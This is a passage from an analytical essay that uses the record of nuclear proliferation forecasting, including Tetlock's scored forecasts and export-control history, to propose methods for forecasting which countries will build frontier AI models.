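Kennedy's forecast is harder to judge, because the partial test ban came a few months later. According to Lavoy, one US intelligence committee thought the cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter anybody, while the CIA expected the ban to be a political and psychological deterrent, except to China, France and Israel. The ban may therefore have discouraged some states, but it would have to explain a very large gap between the 15 or 20 nuclear powers Kennedy had warned of by 1975 and the actual seven. By Hymans's count, only 17 states had launched a dedicated bomb project by 2010. Even if all 17 had started early and succeeded, the total would have stayed below 20, unless policy had also stopped several other states from ever starting.

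Lavoy writes that proliferation slowed considerably because President Johnson made the problem a priority. But new nuclear states appeared about as often in the decade after China's test as before it, and the slowdown came only after 1974. Johnson's policies may have prevented an acceleration, but showing this would require evidence that one was coming.

The case that policy curbed proliferation is stronger from the late 1970s. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb once Washington adopted sanctions policies, and he attributes most of the decline in proliferation to this deterrent. But the sanctions Washington imposed mostly failed. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, explains that this was because the threat had already deterred the states it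 could, leaving only the most determined to be sanctioned.

This comparison is better than a simple count because it tests whether the states most exposed to the policy changed most. It still can't fully isolate the effect of sanctions, because nuclear exporters tightened their rules after India's test and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975. Hymans attributes the same drop in successful projects to bad management.

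Individual countries show how mixed the answer is:

| State | Forecast | What happened | Did later policy prevent a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Able to build within a year (1957) | Stayed out by choice | No |
| Sweden | Programme expected around 1961 (1957) | Opinion had turned against a bomb by 1964 | Probably not |
| Egypt | Might have the bomb by 1985 (Beaton, 1966) | Gave up by the early 1970s, although Israel had the bomb | Partly, since Moscow and Beijing had refused to supply weapons |
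| West Germany | "Almost certain" to follow France (1957) | Signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 | Probably |
| Taiwan | Probably heading towards weapons (1974) | Stopped under American pressure | Yes |

West Germany is the best early case for the objection. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied its interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon an ally to keep it from building a bomb. The 1965 committee had suggested that Washington could make such a threat by telling the Germans that American troops would not stay if West Germany built its own bomb.

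Pelopidas doubts that security guarantees explain much. Britain and France built the bomb despite having one, and many states without one never built it. This fits Gerzhoy's view that a guarantee alone may be too weak, but it also means most abstentions need another explanation.

The lesson about technical capacity still holds despite this objection, because it rests mainly on forecasts that failed before the strong policies existed. The lesson about surprises also holds for the committee's "matter of months", but less clearly for the CIA's 1975 list of ten states, since India's test led to the export rules that made those states' projects harder. The lesson about organisational difficulty is the most in doubt. The failed projects came after 1970, when export controls and pressure were growing, so policy may have caused some of the failures attributed to bad management.

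### Chip controls and the tiers of January 2025

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI since October 2022, when the Commerce Department banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. The department banned those too in October 2023.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers:

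| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | Practically unlimited |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | About 50,000 per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| Bottom | About two dozen, including China and Russia | None |

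The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It resembled a forecast in some ways, since it rested on guesses about which countries were likely to misuse chips or pass them on to China. It put five of the seven states in Microsoft's later ranking of model builders in the top tier, Israel in the middle tier and China in the bottom tier.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department complained that the rule insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. On 15 May the United States and the UAE announced the 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, the rule's basic allowance of 50,000 chips would have needed about 70 megawatts, so the site would have enough power for roughly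 70 times as many. Approved companies could have exceeded the allowance, but a January forecast of the UAE's computing power would still have needed revising by the end of May.

US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case. In June, however, the government tightened controls on models by restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced ones.

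### Why a forecast has to state its policy

A policy change can decide whether a forecast comes true. Suppose that a follower's cost, as a share of the leader's, falls tenfold with each year of lag, roughly the rate in the cost calculation for open and closed models. If a policy change doubled China's compute, its lag would shrink by about 3.6 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 10), for example from eight months to less than five. A 2026 forecast that China will be "within six months" in 2028 therefore also depends on US export policy.

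If a single forecast covers every possible export policy and fails, nobody can tell whether the forecaster misjudged Chinese engineers or American officials. Separate forecasts for each policy would avoid this problem. To take hypothetical numbers, a forecaster could say that China has a 60 per cent chance of being within six months of the frontier if H200 sales continue and a 35 per cent chance if they stop. Readers could then apply their own estimate of how likely the sales are to continue.

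Some nuclear forecasters considered how policy might change the spread of weapons. McNamara's memorandum of February 1963 was titled "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement". The June 1963 estimate, in the version from The Black Vault, has a section on what a test ban, a "nondiffusion agreement" or nuclear-free zones would change. The 1966 estimate warned that the problem could grow because Washington and Moscow might put other aims first. Kennedy gave numbers only for the case in which policy failed, so nobody could use the count of seven nuclear powers in 1975 to measure how much the test ban had achieved.

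### Could alarm hold down the number of AI builders?

Alarm about AI has already led to controls, so a forecast that China will catch up could help delay China. Alarm may have kept the number of states with the bomb low, but it is much less likely to keep the number of frontier AI builders low.

The United States pressed its own allies not to build nuclear weapons. With AI, it has mostly tried to hold back rivals, and its 2025 export rule offered 18 allies nearly unlimited chips. No treaty forbids countries from training frontier models, and many governments are paying to develop their own AI. Robichaud points out that the norm against nuclear weapons grew out of the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has had no comparable event, and people also expect it to bring large benefits.

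There is also little time to agree on controls for AI. The treaty talks that began in earnest in 1965 took three years, and the controls that gave the treaty force took longer. AI followers have recently matched the leaders' models within four to ten months.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that calling the spread of nuclear weapons unavoidable gives states an excuse to acquire them. Forecasts that only two countries will control AI could likewise push others to start their own programmes, and forecasts of a Chinese lead could make American companies spend more. AI forecasters therefore have less reason than Kennedy had to assume that their warnings will lower the number of states that build frontier AI.

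### What the critics say is different

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons for rejecting the comparison. Horowitz also wrote the theory of how armed forces adopt new weapons, so he does not object to comparing technologies in general.

The first reason critics give for doubting the comparison is that AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Klyman and Piliero add that a uranium plant has to do something recognisably different to make bomb material, whereas the same AI system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. Companies also have commercial reasons to build AI, and they produce nearly all the notable models.

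The lesson about technical capacity is weaker for AI. Most states that could build a bomb had no use for one, but nearly every country has a use for good AI, and a company can make money from it without a government decision. A forecaster should therefore expect a larger share of capable countries to try to build frontier AI than tried to build a bomb. Many still won't, because a company or government can usually buy access to a model or download one more cheaply than it can train one. The lesson about organisational difficulty holds up better. Firms have failed to turn money and chips into leading models, as Meta did for a time in 2025, although competition may replace a failed firm sooner than a state can replace a failed bomb programme.

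Horowitz and Kahn's second reason for doubting the comparison is that AI has nothing like plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can keep from everyone else. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls delay rivals but also give them a reason to find substitutes. Klyman and Piliero also criticize the comparison, but they think governments can limit who builds the leading models.

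Klyman and Piliero are closer to the truth about who trains the best models today, since two countries hold about 90 per cent of the compute for training them. Horowitz and Kahn are making a forecast, and part of it has the familiar weakness of considering only capability. They write that Chinese companies "can potentially" match today's chip makers. Whether and when the companies do so also depends on how well they are organised, and the nuclear record is a good reason to assess organisation separately.

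Their third reason is that states benefit from nuclear weapons and AI in different ways. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, so what matters is whether it has one. AI becomes more valuable as it improves, and there is no single point at which a state can be said to have it. It is therefore a mistake to reuse the nuclear question "how many states will have it?" for AI. A better question is how many months a state is behind the best model, which is called its frontier lag. The lessons from nuclear forecasting can still apply to forecasts of that lag.

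Frontier AI also lacks a clear threshold event like a nuclear test, but nuclear status has not always been clear either. Israel has never declared its weapons, and Pelopidas notes that analysts have increasingly counted a state as nuclear once it has enough fissile material for a bomb, without waiting for an explosion. The lesson about surprises still applies and probably matters more for AI, because without a test to show which states have reached the frontier, a striking release such as DeepSeek-R1 can shift opinion further than the evidence justifies.

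### The replies, and a sample of one

Hatz (2025) gives the fullest reply to the critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She accepts most of the differences between the two technologies, including the speed of AI, the role of private firms and the disagreement about AI's dangers. Her main finding is that authors use the comparison in ways that do not require the technologies to be alike.

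She identifies three such uses. Nuclear strategy gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry, as when some writers adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union saw this 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered giving an international body control over all dangerous nuclear work. For warnings, a difference between nuclear technology and AI can be informative if it shows why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

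Her reply works better for some purposes than for others. She selected works that already drew lessons from nuclear history, so the sample contains authors who found that history useful. The works are also about governing AI, and none of her four problem areas involves predicting who will build it.

Her argument about warnings can still be extended to forecasting. The three lessons are about errors that forecasters make, such as reading a list of capable states as a prediction. For the lessons to carry over, AI forecasters have to reason as nuclear forecasters did, but uranium and computer chips needn't have much in common. A number, such as 0.6 new nuclear states a decade, carries over only if the technologies spread in similar ways, and they don't.

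Hatz also reports the objection that the nuclear age happened only once. In the works she reviews, Toby Ord points out that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe call this the problem of a sample of one and add that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz also suggests that the most relevant period may be changing. Early works compared AI with the 1940s and more recent ones with the treaties of the 1960s and later, so the best comparison could change faster than researchers can publish.

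The sample for lessons about forecasters is somewhat larger than one, with dozens of forecasts by agencies and independent scholars over several decades, but these forecasts were far from independent of each other because the forecasters shared sources and reacted to the same few tests. The lesson about surprises is the best supported, because AI now has its own cases in the LLaMA leak and R1. The lesson about capacity has some support from the weak match between chips and model rankings below the top two countries. The lesson about organisational difficulty rests on a few famous firms and, for the bomb, on 17 projects, so it gives forecasters reason to lower their confidence but is too thinly supported to supply exact rates.

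### Does "diffusion" bias AI forecasts?

Pelopidas thinks the word "proliferation" caused part of the error in nuclear forecasting. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter began using it for the spread of nuclear weapons in April 1961. Biologists used the word for cells multiplying by division and had long associated it with cancer. The metaphor suggests that weapons breed more weapons, that one new nuclear state sets off the next, and that the process is a disease that outsiders must treat. It leaves out governments' decisions about whether to build the weapons.

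He checks these suggestions against the record. Even on the most pessimistic count, only 39 of the 192 members of the United Nations had ever engaged in nuclear activities, and only ten states had ever acquired the bomb. Among the states that later stopped, more did so after acquiring a research reactor than before, so getting closer to the technology did not make them continue. Egypt dropped its ambitions after Israel had built a bomb and defeated it in war, although a chain reaction would have pushed it forward. He argues that the metaphor also shaped policy by directing attention to the supply of technology and away from the reasons states wanted it.

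The word "proliferation" can explain at most part of the bias in these forecasts. The CIA's overestimates of 1957 and the twelve-country list of 1960 came before Wohlstetter used the word, when analysts were writing about the "fourth country" and the "Nth country". Pelopidas himself says that the metaphor was not the only source of the bias and that going back to the older word "dissemination" would be no "magical solution".

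People writing about AI tend to say "diffusion". Microsoft used the word for its report, the Biden administration for its rule, and Cottier for his study of GPT-3. In physics, diffusion moves particles around until they are evenly spread, without any choice being involved. The word therefore suggests that spread is automatic and that the gaps will close, though it has no hint of disease. Economists use it to describe people deciding to adopt an invention, so their meaning does include choice.

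Officials also used the word "diffusion" in the 1960s, and it didn't make their forecasts more accurate. In November 1962 Kennedy approved talks with the Soviet Union on "Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons", according to *Memorandum for the Secretary of State* by his national security adviser, Bundy (1962). Three months later, a McNamara memorandum with "diffusion" in its title listed eight possible nuclear states, of which two had the bomb within the decade.

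The word "proliferation" fits the use of AI, which spreads quickly, much better than it fits the building of frontier models. Forecasters can avoid confusing the two by writing out the event they mean, such as "a company based in Brazil trains from scratch a model that is within twelve months of the best".

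## How should one forecast which states will build frontier AI?

Defining the event precisely is useful only if someone can then assign it a sensible probability. Most of the Cold War record suggests that few people could. One later set of nuclear forecasts did much better, and anyone can score them because the forecasters gave probabilities.

### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, had collected at least 25 years earlier. He had asked people how likely each of 20 countries, or any terrorist group, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years.

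Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second counted as specialists because they had worked on nuclear weapons or proliferation. The rest were well-educated generalists.

Three countries on the lists later tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so 5 of the 42 possible events happened within 25 years.

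| Period | Came true | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Score for answering 0% every time | Score for giving every candidate the true average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average | 8% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most candidates never build a bomb, so it is easy to beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50 per cent. The last two columns are a fairer test. The last is especially demanding because it uses the true rate, which nobody could have known in 1988. The specialists did no better than these simple rules over five years, but clearly better over 10 and 25.

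Both groups still slightly overestimated how far the bomb would spread over 25 years. The specialists' probabilities were on average 4 percentage points too high and the others' 6 points too high, which adds up to about one nuclear state too many on a list of 21 candidates. Over ten years the bias was close to zero.

The specialists were better mainly because they distinguished better between countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the team's reply to three commentators, gives the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists put India, Pakistan and North Korea at 71 to 75 per cent, while generalists put them at 51 to 54. Specialists put Germany at 6 per cent, Japan at 5 and Taiwan at 1, though American analysts had at some point expected each of them to build a bomb. One commentator, the political scientist Etel Solingen, suspected that the generalists had assumed that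 any threatened country with the means would build a bomb. Generalists did give slightly higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight such countries.

### How much weight the result can bear

Tetlock and colleagues list most of the study's weaknesses themselves. There were few forecasters, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to enter zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zeros. Tetlock also chose the candidate countries himself. He left out implausible cases such as Iceland but kept Sweden and Argentina, which an attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out.

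The small number of events matters most. The five successes involve only three states, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so the forecasters only had to judge whether it would become openly nuclear-armed. Iran was a near miss, and the specialists had put its chances at 52 per cent on average. When the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When it also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everybody's scores got much worse, and the lead shrank but did not disappear.

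Expertise didn't help with every kind of forecast, either. In 1997 the same people forecast which borders would change and which regions would secede. Specialists on those subjects scored 0.097, slightly worse than the others' 0.092. Daniel Treisman, another of the commentators, thinks expertise helps where causes are regular but not obvious. A bomb requires fissile material, a design and a government that wants it, whereas borders change for various local reasons.

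Building frontier AI looks like a mixture of the two. The need for compute is regular and easy to check. Whether a firm's investors lose patience or its best engineers leave is more like the border questions. Forecasters in 1988 also had four decades of countries that had or hadn't built a bomb to learn from, and they knew that most of the old predictions had been too high. AI forecasters in 2026 have only about six years of cases since GPT-3, so the 1960 forecasters may be the better comparison.

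### Why statistical models did worse

If proliferation has regular causes, a statistical model should be able to find them. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant causes. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result survives. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and checks its predictions on the rest. Random forests split the data repeatedly to find patterns that a simple equation would miss.

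Most of the variables did not explain the existing pattern well, and fewer still improved predictions. In a response to the article, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) report that the models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. They also repeat the article's point that scholars have proposed more explanations than there are cases.

Solingen and Malnight accept most of this but attribute some of it to poor measurement. Solingen's theory is that leaders who want to open their economies tend to avoid the bomb. Models usually measure that preference by trade as a share of the economy. But South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, adopted an export-led policy in 1964, when trade's share was still very low, so the figure would have been misleading. A variable can fail Bell's test because it has no effect or because it measures the wrong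 thing.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, made some of these criticisms earlier. The start and end dates of many bomb programmes are uncertain, and researchers seldom checked whether other plausible dates would change their results. The models left out prestige and the power of officials inside the government. Researchers often chose datasets for convenience, and Montgomery and Sagan use the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan as an example of what can go wrong with ready-made data. Some findings repeated what people already believed or missed what policymakers most needed.

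A researcher could relate each country's GDP, number of computer-science graduates and stock of chips to whether it has a leading AI model. With only seven countries on Microsoft's 2025 list, almost any combination of these factors would fit the existing data, but it would probably predict future cases badly.

The models tried to predict proliferation from general conditions such as wealth and threats, whereas the specialists could use what they knew about particular programmes. By 1997, Pakistan and North Korea plainly had active ones. Arms Control Wonk (2011), reviewing academic work on proliferation, argued that regional experts do not need theories to work out where to look for new cases. The specialists kept their lead when Tetlock's team scored only the hard cases, which suggests they were doing more than keeping up with the news. For AI, this suggests following each developer's projects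 more closely than national statistics.

### Fixing the event and listing the candidates

A forecast needs an event that even opponents would score the same way. For an invented country that has no frontier developer yet, the event could be that an organisation headquartered there releases a model it trained from scratch by 31 December 2029. The model must score at least as high on Epoch AI's index as the best model available twelve months earlier.

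This wording settles the disputes over moving bars, adapted models and Google DeepMind's nationality before they can affect the score. But the forecast can be scored only if Epoch still publishes its index in 2029. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns that a data source that is reliable now may not be later. A forecast about Microsoft's country ranking could no longer be scored, because the May 2026 edition left the ranking out. So the forecaster should name a second measure in advance and say who will decide the outcome if neither is available.

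The deadline is only about three years away so that people can find out if they are forecasting badly and change their method while the question still matters. Open Philanthropy points out that a proper test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years.

The list of candidates should include countries where a developer is training large models now, such as the UAE with Falcon; countries where one tried and stopped, such as Germany with Aleph Alpha; and countries with the money and chips to start. Tetlock used much the same three tests for nuclear candidates. The list should also have an entry for "any other country", because the careful 1960 list of nuclear candidates left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

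The length of the list changes how good a forecaster looks. Two of the 21 candidates from 1997, about 10 per cent, tested a bomb within 25 years. If Tetlock had asked about every member of the United Nations, the rate would have been about 1 per cent, and correct forecasts of zero for countries like Fiji would have improved everybody's Brier score. Scores from lists of different difficulty therefore can't be compared.

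### Finding a base rate

A base rate needs a set of comparable cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt a unique event can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and its probability depends on which cases one groups it with. The number of nuclear newcomers per decade is the wrong base rate for AI, because the two technologies spread differently.

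AI's own record is short, and so far it can only rule out very high estimates of a country's chance of joining the model builders in a given year. No new country joined in the year after DeepSeek-R1. But if ten countries could have, and each had a 26 per cent chance, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that none would (0.74^10).

The record of which countries succeed will quickly become more useful for testing forecasts. A 50 per cent chance of success over three years is about 21 per cent a year. If ten countries each independently had that chance, the probability of no newcomer would be about 10 per cent over one year and 1 per cent over two. Somebody who expects half the candidates to succeed by 2029 will have good reason to reconsider if none has done so by 2028.

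### Four estimates for one country

The next step is to split the event into things that can go wrong. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

| What has to happen by the deadline | Probability, if everything above it has happened | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer there seriously tries | 0.6 | 60% |
| It gets enough compute | 0.5 | 30% |
| It is well enough organised to train a strong model | 0.3 | 9% |
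| It keeps up as the frontier moves | 0.4 | 3.6% |

For the first row, a forecaster can look at funding and public commitments, and at whether the country could more easily buy or download a model. Chip contracts count towards the second only if the developer will use the chips for training and not rent them out. For the third, the best evidence is whether the team has already trained a decent model from scratch, and whether its senior staff are staying. The fourth depends mostly on whether the budget can grow as fast as the leaders' budgets.

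Tetlock and colleagues think a handful of questions might reproduce most of what nuclear specialists did. The questions are whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it stop. PNNL, an American national laboratory, also used expert judgement to set the numbers in its first model of proliferation, then assembled data on more than 150 countries to look for correlations.

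Multiplying the estimates can bias the forecast downward. Each extra row makes the answer smaller, so a forecaster who keeps thinking of obstacles can push any probability close to zero. People also forget that each estimate assumes success in the rows above it. A developer that has raised billions of dollars and secured its chips is probably better run than the average start-up, so 0.3 may be too low for the third row. Raising all four numbers by a fifth doubles the result to about 7.5 per cent, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. The table may also leave out a route. For example, a foreign laboratory could move its headquarters, much as Pakistan got help that no list of its own industry would have shown.

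For these reasons, it helps to have several people fill in the table separately and average their answers. In the nuclear study, the average of enough forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual forecast over every period, and the gain was largest over 25 years.

A forecast over a longer period needs a higher probability, but the probability does not rise in proportion to time. If the chance is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. At 3.6 per cent for every three years, the chance over nine years is 10.4 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who began with a five-year forecast of 10 per cent or more mostly raised it too little for longer periods. For AI the formula is only a starting point, because the cost of staying near the frontier rises every year and the chance may not stay at 3.6 per cent.

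### Stating the policy

The 0.5 for compute includes a guess about whether the United States will keep selling advanced chips to this country, and it is better to show that guess. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that sales continue, and that the developer has a 0.7 chance of getting enough compute if they do and a 0.2 chance if they stop. The average is still 0.5 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2), but the forecast for the country is 5.0 per cent if sales continue and 1.4 per cent if they stop.

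After the deadline, only the forecast for the policy that happened gets a score. An official can also compare the two numbers to see what the policy might achieve. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues agree with the political scientist Paul Poast that policymakers would find this kind of forecast much more useful than a single figure. For Iran, they say, knowing how the odds of a bomb would change with lighter or heavier sanctions is more helpful than knowing the probability alone.

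### Ten countries

If ten countries each have a 3.6 per cent chance, the expected number of newcomers is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.964^10, or about 31 per cent. A forecaster who made the same estimate for compute but left out the other three rows, as readers of the 1960 list did, would give each country a 50 per cent chance and expect five newcomers.

The 31 per cent is right only if the ten countries' chances are independent, and they aren't. The countries buy chips from the same few companies under the same American rules, learn from the same Chinese open models, and compete for the same engineers. If a good free model leads one government to give up on building its own, it will lead others to do the same. Success in one country could also make success elsewhere less likely, by using up staff and investors' money.

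The forecaster's own mistakes are a shared cause too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that training has become much easier than most people think. In that case each country has a 30 per cent chance, and otherwise each has only about 0.7 per cent. The average is still 3.6 per cent, and the expected number of newcomers is still 0.36. Other results change a lot:

| | Countries independent | Countries share one cause |
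|---|---|---|
| Expected newcomers | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one | 31% | 16% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.5% | 6% |

A shared cause makes the most likely result, "none", even more likely, but it also makes three or more newcomers thirteen times as likely. The nuclear forecasters who feared a domino effect mistook this unlikely outcome for the expected one. A forecaster should therefore give a probability for "three or more" as well as one for each country, because the individual probabilities are the same in both columns.

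### Scoring the two forecasts

These are the average Brier scores over the ten countries, depending on how many get there:

| Newcomers | 3.6% for each | 50% for each (compute only) | 0% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.187 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.280 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Five | 0.465 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The forecast that uses all four rows will score better than the compute-only forecast unless three or more countries build frontier AI. The compute-only forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, but its mistake will still be visible in the number of countries that succeed. If ten countries each had an independent 50 per cent chance, one or none would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time.

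The Brier rule is useful here because it discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when *f* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. Kennedy, who was arguing for a treaty, had no such reason to avoid a frightening number.

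The last column shows that a forecaster who gives every country zero does about as well as the careful forecaster, with far less work. To do clearly better, the careful forecaster has to say which countries are more likely to build frontier AI. Suppose the expected total is still 0.36, but one country gets 20 per cent and the other nine get just under 2 per cent each. If the favourite is the only newcomer, the score is 0.064, compared with 0.094 for the forecaster who treated all ten alike. If a different country is the only newcomer, the score is 0.101. Tetlock's specialists scored better than the generalists in the same way. Their probabilities were about as well calibrated, but they were much better at separating the countries that would test from those that would not.

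Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different rule, the logarithmic score, for disasters that must not be missed. A forecaster who gave an event probability *f* scores −ln(*f*) if it happens, so a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score. The arrival of one more AI developer is not usually that sort of disaster, but the infinite penalty is still a good reason never to enter zero, even for "any other country".

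### Deciding beforehand what a surprise means

A forecaster can avoid the kind of over-reaction that followed R1 by choosing some likely signs in advance and writing down how much each would matter.

For the invented country, a good sign would be a local developer releasing, within the next year, a model trained from scratch that is no more than eighteen months behind the best models. Suppose this is 60 per cent likely if the country is going to reach the frontier by 2029 and 20 per cent likely if it isn't. If such a model appears, Bayes' rule raises the forecast from 3.6 per cent to about 10 per cent (0.0216 ÷ 0.2144). If none appears, the forecast falls to about 1.8 per cent. Writing down the lower forecast matters as much as writing down the higher one, because forecasters rarely announce a revision when nothing has happened.

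The forecaster should also note which row of the table each surprise would change, and for which countries. A cheaper training method, if published, would raise the second row for every country. A brilliant team that keeps its methods secret would raise the third row for its own country only. A change in American export rules would affect the second row for all the countries it covers, but would provide no new evidence about their engineers.

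Tetlock and colleagues want researchers who disagree about long-range forecasting to state in advance what result they expect from a study and how far a different one would change their minds. Otherwise, they argue, either side can explain away almost any result. The same goes for people who have spent years saying that AI will spread everywhere, or that it never will.

### Forecasts that are still open

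Several published predictions about AI builders have yet to come due, or have no deadline at all:

| Forecast | What would settle it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch: Microsoft will not be among the top four laboratories in 2026 | A ranking at the end of the year | An agreed ranking |
| Doubleword: open models catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026 | The lag on that day | One agreed test |
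| Kumar and Manning: number of models above set amounts of training compute by 2028 | A count at the end of 2028 | Any link to states |
| Michael Kratsios: models that rely on distillation may not hold up as American firms get better at stopping it | A growing Chinese lag | A date, a size and a probability |

The first three predictions have dates, which makes them better than much of what people said in 2023. Doubleword's prediction is the clearest example of extending a trend without considering its causes. It leaves out whether Chinese firms will keep publishing their weights, which alone could decide the result. Kumar and Manning's projection is the most careful, but it covers what developers worldwide will have the compute to do, so it can't be used to predict whether Japan will have a frontier model.

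None of the four gives a probability that a named country will become a builder, though the procedure is meant to produce such forecasts. The people best placed to collect them already work on related questions. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute builds on Tetlock's work, convenes experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress and nuclear risk, and makes conditional forecasts about policies. Public platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability, could put the same question to more people.

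A good set of forecasting questions would ask whether each of about ten countries will build frontier AI by the end of 2029, with separate answers for looser and tighter chip exports, and then ask for the chance of three or more newcomers. Some of the countries should be hard to predict, because Tetlock and colleagues warn that if the questions are too easy, virtually everyone gets everything right. Asking whether Norway will build a bomb would be too easy, as would asking whether the United States will build frontier AI. South Korea would be a better choice. On Microsoft's figures it was 5.9 months behind the frontier in late 2025, based on one small model, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it will still be within twelve months in 2029.
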